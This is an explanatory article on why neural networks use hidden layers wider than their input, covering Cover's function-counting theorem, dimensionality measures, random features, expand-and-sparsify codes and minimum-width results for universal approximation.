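# Hidden layers wider than their input: what dimensional expansion does to learning in neural networks

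## What does it mean for a hidden layer to be wider than its input?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. It works in stages called layers, which are made up of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total to produce a single number. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers their units produce are called activations. The final step, called the readout, is a linear map from a hidden layer to the output, which uses weighted sums and biases but no activation function.

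The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Many networks map their input to a hidden layer with more units than the input has numbers, then map the result back to something narrower. Some circuits in animal brains have the same structure. The widening step is called dimensional expansion, and the expansion ratio is the width of the hidden layer divided by the width of its input. This step adds no information, because the network computes the hidden activations from the input alone.

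Large language models nevertheless expand dozens of times over. In a transformer, the architecture behind most of them, every token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector that passes from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream, and each block of the network adds its output to it. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and the expansion happens there. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, write the plain version of such a block as

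FFN(x) = W_down σ(W_up x + b₁) + b₂

where W_up widens the vector, σ is the activation function and W_down contracts the result. In GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, the expansion ratio is 4, so the smallest version turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and then back into 768. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, puts the ratio at 2.67 for Meta's LLaMA and between roughly 2.4 and 5.8 for the Qwen models, and traces such choices to rules of thumb.

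A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and biases in small steps to reduce its error on a set of examples. The aim is generalisation, meaning low error on inputs outside that set. A network that fits its examples closely but does badly on new inputs has overfitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts from three classical questions about deep learning: which functions a network can represent efficiently, when training reaches a useful one, and why a high-capacity network can perform well on inputs outside its training examples. Extra width is relevant to all three, and an argument that answers one can leave the other two open.

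### Three points on a line

Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 belongs to another. A readout attached directly to the input can only compute wx + b and check the sign, so it splits the number line at a single point. Wherever that point is, 0 is on the same side as −1, 1 or both, so no threshold separates the classes.

Adding a hidden layer of two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), gives an expansion ratio of 2. The layer maps the input −1 to the point (0,1), 0 to (0,0), and 1 to (1,0). The line h₁ + h₂ = 1/2 separates (0,0) from the other two points, so a readout that computes h₁ + h₂ − 1/2 classifies all three correctly.

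In terms of the original input, that readout computes |x| − 1/2. The absolute value of x was always a function of x, but no weighted sum of x could produce it, and after the expansion a weighted sum can. Nor has anything gone missing, since h₁ − h₂ gives back x itself. (Cover's theorem generalises the example, by counting how many ways of labelling a set of points a readout can separate as the number of dimensions grows.)

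The ReLU is essential here. Without it the two units compute x and −x, and the three inputs land on (−1,1), (0,0) and (1,−1), still in a row, only now along a diagonal. A readout ah₁ + bh₂ + c then equals (a − b)x + c, which is one cut of the original line again. The same algebra works at any size. Feed one linear map into another and the result is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear map with different weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the point by asking what the extra parameters of such a hidden layer have bought, and the answer is nothing: an equivalent model without the layer exists for every setting of the weights. A million linear units would leave the readout with exactly the functions it had before.

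Even with a nonlinearity, a wider layer spreads the data into the extra dimensions only if its weights and biases suit the data. If the inputs in the example are shifted to 1, 2 and 3, ReLU(x) returns x unchanged and ReLU(−x) always returns zero, so the points stay on a line and the classes stay mixed. The layer separates the classes again only if its biases shift with the data, as in ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(2 − x).

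### Three things called dimension

"The dimension of the hidden layer" can refer to at least three numbers, and disputes about expansion often arise because people have measured different ones. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish them for brain recordings, and the same distinctions apply to artificial networks.

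The first number is the width, which counts the axes of the space in which activations could lie and depends only on the architecture. Jazayeri and Ostojic call it the ambient dimension. The second is the linear dimension, which they call the embedding dimension. It is the number of independent directions over which the activations actually spread. The third is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, even if that surface is curved.

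The standard illustration of intrinsic and linear dimension is a ring. One angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. A flat ring takes up two linear dimensions, and a warped one takes up three or more. In mice, the activity of the cells that track head direction forms a ring, with each position corresponding to a direction. This ring twists through the space of firing rates, and its linear dimension is much larger than 1.

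The three-point example behaves in the same way. If x runs over the whole interval from −1 to 1, the hidden activations trace an L, down the vertical axis from (0,1) to the origin and then along the horizontal axis to (1,0). The L spans both directions of the plane, so its linear dimension is 2. Its intrinsic dimension is still 1, because the single number x locates every point on it. No layer of this kind can raise the intrinsic dimension.

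The linear dimension is the one that matters for a readout, because a readout projects the activations onto a direction. Bending the data therefore helps only if it moves points in a direction the data did not already span. The linear units x and −x gave no benefit because they doubled the width but left the linear dimension at 1.

### Counting directions by their variance

The rank of the activations is the exact number of linear directions they span, but a direction in which they barely vary adds as much to the rank as one in which they vary a great deal. Researchers therefore often weight directions by variance. They subtract each unit's mean and compute the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of units varies together. They then take the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along the perpendicular directions that best describe the activations.

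The participation ratio condenses them into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio never exceeds the rank, and it equals D if D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count, since adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

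Effective rank, the second such count, goes back to Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*. Divide each eigenvalue by the total, so that the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

For the three hidden points (0,1), (0,0) and (1,0), the larger covariance eigenvalue is 1/3, along the direction that separates the outer two points from each other. The smaller is 1/9, along the direction that separates both of them from the middle point, which is the direction that solves the problem. The participation ratio is (4/9)² / (1/9 + 1/81) = 1.6. The eigenvalues account for 3/4 and 1/4 of the total variance, which gives an effective rank of about 1.75. Both measures were 1 for the raw input.

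| | Raw input x | Linear units x, −x | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1 | about 1.75 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Readout separates the classes | no | no | yes |

Something similar happens in a transformer. GPT-2's 3,072 feed-forward units receive a linear map of 768 numbers, so before the activation function their values can spread over at most 768 directions. When Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models and compared the activations before and after the activation function, the participation ratio was consistently higher after it. However, in models trained with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and without the usual normalisation layers, the activation function left the spread almost unchanged in the early layers.

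The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones extra weight. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, and *BenchScope* (2026) both derive this from a common family of entropies. For example, a layer with ten directions of variance 1 and a thousand of variance 0.01 has a rank of 1,010, an effective rank of 200 and a participation ratio of about 40. These measures differ in how much weight they give to the low-variance directions, and none of them is the true dimension. For a very wide layer, the choice of measure can determine whether the added units appear to be used.

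Names and conventions for these measures also vary. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, while Jha and Reagen call the participation ratio "hard rank" and the entropy-based count "soft rank". Roy and Vetterli defined their measure on the singular values of a matrix. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, but those of the table of centred activations are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so using the table gives the three hidden points a score of 1.93 instead of 1.75. Omitting centring raises the participation ratio of the same points to exactly 2. For text embeddings, however, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports smaller values without centring, because the shared mean direction dominates.

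A more serious problem is sample size. Three centred points span at most two dimensions, so a layer of a thousand units tested on three inputs would have a measured participation ratio of at most 2. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded units and γ the true value. If many units are recorded, a true value of 100 would be measured as about 50 on 100 inputs. Low values from small samples are therefore weak evidence that a wide layer's width is going unused.

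Intrinsic dimension needs a different estimator, because the eigenvalues can be the same for a bent curve and a filled plane. A popular one, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. The median ratio is 2 on a one-dimensional curve. In ten dimensions it is about 1.07, because neighbours in high-dimensional space tend to be almost equally far away.

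In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) compared width, linear dimension and intrinsic dimension in language models of different sizes. The linear dimension, measured as the number of directions that cover 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to the width of the residual stream and was on the order of a thousand. The intrinsic dimension stayed around ten. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports similar intrinsic dimensions, from 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models.

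The last of these works divides intrinsic dimension by width and calls the result, 1 to 3%, "dimension utilization". A low value does not show that the rest of the width is spare. By the same measure, the L-shaped curve uses half of its plane, yet removing either unit would make the classes inseparable again. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data, which does not determine how many directions the readout needs. Del Giudice warns against treating variance-weighted counts as approximations to intrinsic dimension, since they can be higher or lower. The count is higher for the L-shaped curve and lower for his example of a long, thin solid ellipsoid, which has an intrinsic dimension of 3 and an effective rank of 1.5.

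### Wider than the input, or larger than the data set

"Wide" can also mean that a hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, which is unrelated to whether it has more units than its input. A layer of 500 units that receives 1,000-pixel images is narrower than its input, but if only 100 images are available for training, it has five times as many units as examples.

The second comparison explains a well-known peak in test error, the error on new inputs. Theorists study it in random-features models, where the hidden weights are random and frozen and training adjusts only the readout, so each hidden unit contributes one fitted parameter. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) distinguishes the number of hidden units N, the number of inputs d and the number of examples n. In a simulation in *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020), d is 128 and n is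 512. The hidden layer becomes wider than its input just past 128 units, but test error doesn't change sharply there. It rises sharply at 512 units, where the readout can fit every training example exactly, and falls again at larger widths. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same peak when the width is fixed and the number of examples grows, with the error peaking when n reaches N.

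Strictly, the number of examples should be compared with the number of fitted parameters, not the number of units. The three-point network has two hidden units, more than its one input but fewer than its three examples. Yet its readout has three adjustable parameters, two weights and a bias, which are enough to produce any output values for the three examples. When training also adjusts the hidden weights, parameters far outnumber units, and a layer's width is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. The GPT-2 model that Jha and Reagen trained on 2.1 billion tokens of code has 125 million parameters, about one for every 17 tokens, even though GPT-2's standard design makes each feed-forward layer four times as wide as its input.

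## Why does expansion make classes easier to separate?

Three points can be labelled with two classes in eight ways. A readout on the number line can produce all but two of these: the labelling in the example above, with −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other, and its reverse. After the ReLU expansion, the readout can produce all eight. Cover's function-counting theorem gives such counts for any number of points and dimensions, and it is the usual mathematical argument for expanding an input.

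### Counting the labellings

The theorem usually carries the date 1965, though Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had proved it a year earlier in a report for the US Air Force. Take P points in N dimensions and suppose that any N of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Such points are in general position. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane, and it labels each point by the side on which the point lies. Of the 2^P possible labellings, hyperplanes through the origin can produce exactly

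C(P, N) = 2 × [binomial(P − 1, 0) + binomial(P − 1, 1) + … + binomial(P − 1, N − 1)]

where binomial(P − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P − 1. These labellings are the linearly separable ones.

A bias lets the readout use hyperplanes that don't pass through the origin. It is equivalent to a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so it adds one to N. With a bias, the number line has N = 2 and C(3, 2) = 6, and the two ReLU units have N = 3 and C(3, 3) = 8.

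There are 1,024 ways to assign ten points to two classes. In three dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate the classes in 92 of them, or 9%. In five dimensions it can separate them in exactly half, and in eight dimensions in 1,004, or 98%.

The proof adds one point at a time. Start with a separable labelling of P points, then add a new point. The old labelling always extends to at least one separable labelling of all P + 1 points, because the new point has to fall on one side or the other. It extends to two if some hyperplane that produces it also passes through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom and turns the problem into one in N − 1 dimensions, so C(P, N − 1) of the old labellings extend twice. Hence

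C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

For example, nine points in three dimensions have 74 separable labellings. In 18 of these, a tenth point can take either label and the labelling stays separable, so ten points have 74 + 18 = 92. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the binomial sum by applying the rule repeatedly until only one point is left, which has two labellings in any number of dimensions.

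The count predates Cover, who traces the standard proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli and lists several people who had already used the result to count separable labellings. Cover then applies it to points transformed by a nonlinear map. If the mapped points are in general position, the same formula holds, with N now the number of dimensions after the map.

Ten points in a plane can be labelled with two classes in 1,024 ways. A straight line has three adjustable coefficients, for x, y and the constant, so N is 3 and lines can separate 92 of these labellings. Adding the coordinates x², xy and y² raises N to 6 and allows boundaries that are ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas as well as lines. These boundaries can separate 764 labellings, or 75%, provided that no six of the points lie on one such curve. Adding the cubic terms raises N to 10, and every labelling is then separable.

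### Two points per dimension

C(P, N) divided by 2^P is the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads. With 2N points there are 2N − 1 tosses, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half. Cover therefore proposed 2N, or two points per dimension, as the natural capacity of a linear separator. If points arrive one by one with random labels, 2N is also the average number that a hyperplane can separate before the first failure.

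The threshold becomes sharper as the number of dimensions grows. In five dimensions, 64% of labellings are separable for nine points and 38% for eleven. In a thousand dimensions, practically all labellings of 1,800 points are separable, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points is. At two points per dimension, expanding a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 raises the capacity of a readout without a bias from 1,536 points to 6,144, if the expanded points are in general position.

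*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) contrasts this capacity with the better-known Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a classifier can label in every possible way. For hyperplanes through the origin in N dimensions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is N. Capacity is twice as large because it requires only half of the labellings, though it requires them for almost every set of points rather than just one.

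### Kernels and random features

Listing products of coordinates soon becomes expensive. An image of 784 pixels has 308,505 terms of degree two or less. Many learning algorithms, however, use the data only through inner products, which multiply two vectors entry by entry and sum the results. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two expanded vectors without computing the expansion φ. The Gaussian kernel is

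k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Its expansion has infinitely many dimensions, and any finite set of distinct points becomes linearly independent in it, so every labelling of every training set is separable.

The cost shifts from the number of dimensions to the number of examples, because the algorithm needs a kernel value for each pair. Half a million examples make about 125 billion pairs. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the infinite expansion with a finite random one:

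z(x) = √(2/D) × [cos(ω₁·x + b₁), …, cos(ω_D·x + b_D)]

For the Gaussian kernel, each entry of the weight vectors ω comes from a standard normal distribution, and each b is a random angle between 0 and 2π. This is a random-features model with D hidden units and a cosine activation function.

The inner product z(x)·z(y) approximates the kernel because of a trigonometric identity. Twice the product of two cosines is the cosine of the difference of their angles plus the cosine of their sum. The random angle b cancels in the difference, leaving cos(ω·(x − y)), whose average over all ω is the Gaussian kernel. The cosine of the sum still contains b and averages to zero. With more units, the inner product gets closer to these averages. For an error of at most ε on all pairs of inputs in a bounded region, D must be on the order of d/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the input dimension.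 The required expansion ratio D/d therefore depends mainly on the accuracy, and halving the error requires about four times the width.

Rahimi and Recht tested how many units are enough in practice. On Adult, a set of census records with 123 inputs, 500 random frequencies gave a test error of 14.9% after nine seconds of training. An exact kernel method took seven minutes and reached 15.1%. On Forest Cover, which has 54 inputs, even 5,000 frequencies left an error of 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact method. A different random expansion, which lays 50 randomly shifted grids over the input space, also reached 2.2%. Each grid cell has its own unit, which is 1 for inputs inside the cell and 0 otherwise. Rahimi and Recht say the grids do better because they keep nearby inputs together, which helps on tasks that depend on memorising many examples.

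### Keeping only the largest entries

Expand-and-sparsify codes also make each unit respond to a small region, but they do it by applying a random linear map and keeping only the largest outputs. In *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, Dasgupta and Tosh (2020) multiply an input of d numbers, scaled to length 1, by a random matrix with m rows, where m is much larger than d. They then set the k largest results to 1 and the rest to 0. The coding level, the average fraction of active units, is k/m. The model is a simplification of the fly's olfactory circuit, which expands about 50 signals to some 2,000 cells and keeps about 5% of them active.

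Each row of the matrix is a random direction, and a unit is active when its direction is among the k closest to the input x, so each unit responds to one patch of the input space. The network can approximate a function f if each unit's readout weight is the average of f over its patch and the output is the mean weight of the k active units. If the patches are small and f changes slowly, all k weights are close to f(x). This is nearly the same as nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the closest training examples, but with random directions in place of the examples.

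Dasgupta and Tosh prove that, with high probability, the error is nowhere larger than

c × λ × (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

as long as k is at least on the order of d log m. Here λ is the fastest rate at which f changes and c depends only on d. This is a universal approximation result: with enough units, a linear readout of the code can come as close to f as desired, even though nothing in the hidden layer is trained.

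The number of units needed can be enormous. At a fixed k, halving the bound takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, which is 512 times as many for 10 inputs and more than 500 trillion times as many for 50. With the fly's numbers, the factor (4k/m)^(1/(d−1)) is still 0.97, so the theorem does not explain why 2,000 cells would be sufficient.

Dasgupta and Tosh show that this code does not benefit when the data have low intrinsic dimension. If the inputs lie on a circle in a d-dimensional space and k is 1, only about m^(1/(d−1)) units are ever active. In four dimensions that is roughly 100 out of a million, because most units' random directions are far from the circle, so another unit always responds more strongly. Giving each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit is active for a fraction k/m of inputs, makes the exponent depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of d.

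Sinha and Tosh (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, use the original code to estimate a probability density, meaning how concentrated the data are around each point. For every unit, they record the fraction of n samples that activate it. The estimate at x is the sum of these fractions over the k units active for x, multiplied by a constant. If the density is smooth to degree β (β = 1 means that its rate of change is bounded), the largest error shrinks as

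(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d − 1))

They also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate on the sphere when d is above 4. The same estimate locates the peaks of a density at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors. But the optimal rate is slow. For β = 1 and ten inputs, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many samples, ignoring the logarithm. The layer must also grow in proportion to n, with a constant that rises exponentially with d. The code thus matches classical methods such as nearest neighbours, but has the same difficulty in high dimensions.

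In experiments at practical widths, a random expansion can do nearly as well as a trained one, but it needs far more units. Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, compared the two on 121 prediction tasks, with at most 10% of the units active. On the classification tasks, training the expansion raised accuracy by a median of 3.4 percentage points when the layer was as wide as its input, 1.0 point at 16 times that width, and a statistically insignificant 0.13 points at 256 times.

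Sparsity did little harm in layers at least twice as wide as the input, where the trained sparse layer always scored within 0.7 points of an ordinary ReLU layer of the same width. Asghari and colleagues also tested the sparse activation in a small transformer language model. Keeping 10% of the units active left prediction quality essentially unchanged. Keeping only 3% active raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 4.6%, though the increase was smaller in wider layers.

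### Where the counting argument falls short

The N in Cover's formula can be smaller than the width of the layer. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) treats general position as a weak condition, and points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability 1, but the condition has to hold after the expansion. If the expanded points lie in a subspace, N is the dimension of that subspace. With the linear units x and −x, for example, the count for three points stays at six. Similarly, a thousand units with a quadratic activation function on two inputs can only form combinations of 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so N never exceeds 6.

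Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theorem to data that are not in general position. They find that capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible part of the data after the expansion. In a ReLU layer with d-dimensional inputs, all inputs that activate the same units go through the same linear map plus a constant, so together they span at most d + 1 dimensions. The layer's capacity by this definition is therefore at most 2(d + 1), however wide it is. This limit reflects the worst case, in which all the points activate the same units, and the layer can separate many more points when they activate different sets of units.

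General position also ignores distances. Points that deviate from a subspace by only a billionth still count as outside it, although a readout would need huge weights to use such a small deviation.

Real labels are not random either, and Cover noted that his report left out "bunching according to category". *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) therefore counts only admissible labellings, such as those that give two similar handwritten zeros the same label. The share of all 2^P labellings that are separable is a poor guide to whether the one the task requires is separable. On the number line, a readout could produce six of the eight labellings, but not the one the task required. Conversely, two well-separated clusters, one for each class, need no expansion, even if they contain millions of points.

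The theorem also concerns only the training points. Cover asked when a separable labelling of these points determines the label of a new one. It does not if one separating hyperplane puts the new point in the first class and another puts it in the second. By the argument in the proof, this happens for C(P, N − 1) of the C(P, N) separable labellings. For ten training points, the two shares rise together:

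| Dimensions N | Separable labellings | Share of all 1,024 | Share of separable labellings that leave a new point undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92 | 9% | 22% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% | 51% |
| 6 | 764 | 75% | 67% |
| 8 | 1,004 | 98% | 93% |

In high dimensions, nearly every new point is undetermined until there are more than two training points per dimension. The share of undetermined points falls to a third at four training points per dimension and a tenth at eleven. Extra dimensions therefore make a training set easier to separate but make its labels less informative about new points. An undetermined point may still be classified correctly, because training selects one hyperplane from the many that fit. Explanations of why wide models generalise depend heavily on which one it selects.

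## Can a network manage without a layer wider than its input?

Cover's theorem concerns one expansion followed by one readout. A deep network can instead transform its input many times without widening it. The standard test uses two input features. One class fills a disc of radius 1, and the other fills a ring around it, between radius 2 and radius 3. No straight line separates them, so the hidden layers have to rearrange the plane before the readout.

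Suppose each hidden layer has two units, and the layers together form a continuous one-to-one map, so they don't tear the plane or send two inputs to the same point. The map can stretch and bend the plane, but it turns the ring into another closed band with the disc still inside. A straight line with the whole band on one side also has everything inside the band on that side, including the disc. The readout therefore can't separate the ring from the disc, however many layers come before it.

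A third dimension removes the obstacle. If each point gets the height x² + y², the disc reaches a height of 1 and the ring starts at 4, so a horizontal plane at height 2 separates them. A hidden layer of three ReLU units, with an expansion ratio of only 1.5, can also separate them if the units' weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart. The sum of their activations is always between 0.87 and 1 times the distance from the centre, so it is at most 1 on the disc and at least 1.73 on the ring. A readout that thresholds this sum at 1.3 separates the classes with a hexagonal boundary.

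### Deep networks no wider than their input

The argument above does not quite cover ReLU networks, because ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero and so is not one-to-one. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) covers them with a theorem about level sets, which are sets of inputs that share the same output, such as a decision boundary. If a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer has more units than there are inputs, then no matter how deep it is, it cannot approximate any function whose level sets include a bounded piece, such as a closed loop. The activation function must be uniformly continuous and a limit of one-to-one functions. ReLU meets these conditions, as do sigmoids, the S-shaped functions common in older networks.

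The proof first replaces the network with an almost identical one-to-one version. It gives ReLU's flat part a very slight slope and makes a tiny change to any weight matrix that flattens the space, so that the matrix is invertible. The hidden layers now map the input space one-to-one onto an open region, and the readout cuts this region with a hyperplane. The cut runs to the region's edge, which corresponds to infinity in the original space, so every piece of every level set is unbounded. Johnson then shows that functions with this property cannot converge to one without it.

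Johnson also trained two small networks on a disc and a ring. The network with six hidden layers of two units each learned a boundary that curved around the disc but left a neck leading out through the ring. The other, with one hidden layer of three units, easily learned a closed loop.

The condition on the activation function matters because GELU, which dips below zero before it rises, can fold the plane and lay one part over another. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) tested this on two interlocked rings, a three-dimensional relative of the disc and ring, using networks with three units per layer. They prove that no such network with a monotonic activation, one that never changes direction, can separate the rings. Over 30 training runs at each depth, the best ReLU network reached 92.8% accuracy, while the best GELU networks reached 100% at several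 depths. But GELU networks averaged only about 90% at moderate depths, so training did not always find a solution that the network could represent.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Ren and Lim looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after projecting it to three dimensions. The best non-monotonic activation scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the best monotonic one on deer and dogs, which often appeared linked, and 0.1 points higher on frogs and ships, which rarely did. But links in a three-dimensional projection may not exist among the original 3,072 pixel values, and Ren and Lim describe the result as correlational.

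### Adding empty dimensions

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input, so h becomes h + f(h). As the number of layers grows and the steps shrink, the network approaches a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which h moves along a smooth path with velocity f. Two paths can never meet, because the position at a given time determines the rest of the path. The map from start to finish is therefore continuous and one-to-one, so the disc stays inside the ring. Even on a line, a neural ODE cannot swap the points −1 and 1, because their paths would have to cross.

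Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, proposed appending zeros to the input. The zeros add no information, and the data initially keeps the same linear dimension, but the flow can then lift the disc out of the plane. In their experiments with a disc and a ring, the ordinary model eventually fitted the training points by squeezing the disc through gaps between the sampled points of the ring, which made it generalise poorly. When they removed slices of the data from training, the ordinary model's error on those slices stayed high, while the augmented model's error fell almost to zero.

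Augmentation also helped on images. With equal numbers of parameters, it raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10. Trapped classes were probably not the reason, since an image already has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Augmented Neural ODEs* also reports simpler flows that take fewer steps to compute, and *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) describes the benefits on images as subtle, consisting of better performance and fewer steps. These gains are evidence that extra dimensions make a solution easier to reach, but they don't show that a solution requires them.

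### The minimum width

Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, found that the minimum width a ReLU network of unlimited depth needs to approximate every continuous function with d inputs and one output is exactly d + 1. Here, approximating a function means keeping the error small everywhere in a bounded region. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same minimum for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

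In their construction, d units copy the input from layer to layer, with biases large enough to keep the copies positive so that ReLU does not change them. The remaining unit holds a running estimate y of the output. Each layer replaces y with the larger or smaller of y and some linear function ℓ of the input, using identities such as max(y, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(y − ℓ). With m outputs the method needs m running estimates, so d + m units are always enough. The depth can be very large. For a function of ten inputs with a bounded rate of change, halving the error multiplies the bound on the depth by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

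Other theorems give smaller widths because they average the error over all inputs. In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) found a minimum width of d + 1 or m, whichever is larger, when the inputs range over the whole space. Their network first encodes the input as a single number, for instance by writing its rounded coordinates one after another as digits, and then decodes that number into the output, so it doesn't have to store the input and the output side by side.

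Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, showed that the extra unit is unnecessary when inputs lie in a bounded region. For d inputs and m outputs, the minimum width is then the largest of d, m and 2, so a network with at least two inputs and no more outputs than inputs needs no layer wider than its input. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) had already reached this width with leaky ReLU, and *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) extends the result to a broad class of activation functions.

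| Error that must be small | Inputs | Minimum width of a ReLU network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Bounded region | d + 1 for one output | Hanin and Sellke |
| Largest | Bounded region | d + m if d is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and m is at most d | Chu and Weinkove |
| Average | Whole space | The larger of d + 1 and m | Park and colleagues |
| Average | Bounded region | The largest of d, m and 2 | Kim and colleagues |

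The disc and ring show why the answers differ. A network with two units per layer can classify every point correctly except those in a corridor that joins the disc to the outside. A corridor 0.01 wide covers about 0.06% of the ring, and narrowing it can make the average error as small as desired. The largest error does not shrink, because points in the corridor are still misclassified. On the whole plane, even the total error stays large, because the corridor never ends. The region that a ReLU network of width d assigns to the disc's class has either zero or infinite area.

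A narrow corridor can also go unnoticed in practice. If a thousand points were chosen at random on the ring, fewer than one, on average, would fall in a corridor 0.01 wide. The impossibility theorems concern continuous regions, and Johnson points out that any labelling of a finite set of points extends to a function that satisfies the theorem's constraint.

The second row of the table comes from *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space* (Chu and Weinkove, 2026), which generalises Hwang's earlier argument about maps from the plane to itself. Hwang's example doubles the angle of every point on a circle, so that one trip around the input circle makes two trips around the output circle. To approximate this map, a network of width 3 would have to wind a closed curve twice around a cylinder without the curve crossing itself, which is impossible, so the minimum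 width is 4. The exact minimum is still unknown for most other numbers of inputs and outputs, and Chu and Weinkove do not expect it to be d + m in every case with no more outputs than inputs.

None of these theorems requires a large expansion. For a network with 768 inputs and one output, the strictest requires a width of 769 units. With 768 outputs, a width of 1,536 is always enough, which is an expansion ratio of 2. The theorems allow any depth, whereas a feed-forward block in a transformer has a single hidden layer.

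### How much a ReLU layer erases

A wider layer can also prevent the activation function from discarding information. A ReLU layer without biases needs at least 2d units to give a different output for every possible d-dimensional input. At least d units must be active in any direction from the origin, because fewer than d numbers cannot determine d coordinates. The units that are active in one direction are inactive in the opposite direction, which therefore needs another d active units. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives constructions that reach this minimum. The simplest uses ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input coordinate x, as in the three-point example, where subtracting one from the other recovered x.

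A layer with random weights needs more units than this, at least 4d. If the weights come from a normal distribution, about half the units are active for any given input, so 2d units leave d active on average. But the layer must have at least d active units in every direction. Cover's count shows that hyperplanes can produce nearly every labelling of slightly fewer than 2d random points, so if we choose nearly 2d units, there is almost certainly a direction in which they are all inactive. Only about half of the other units are active in that direction, so the layer needs another 2d units to have d active.

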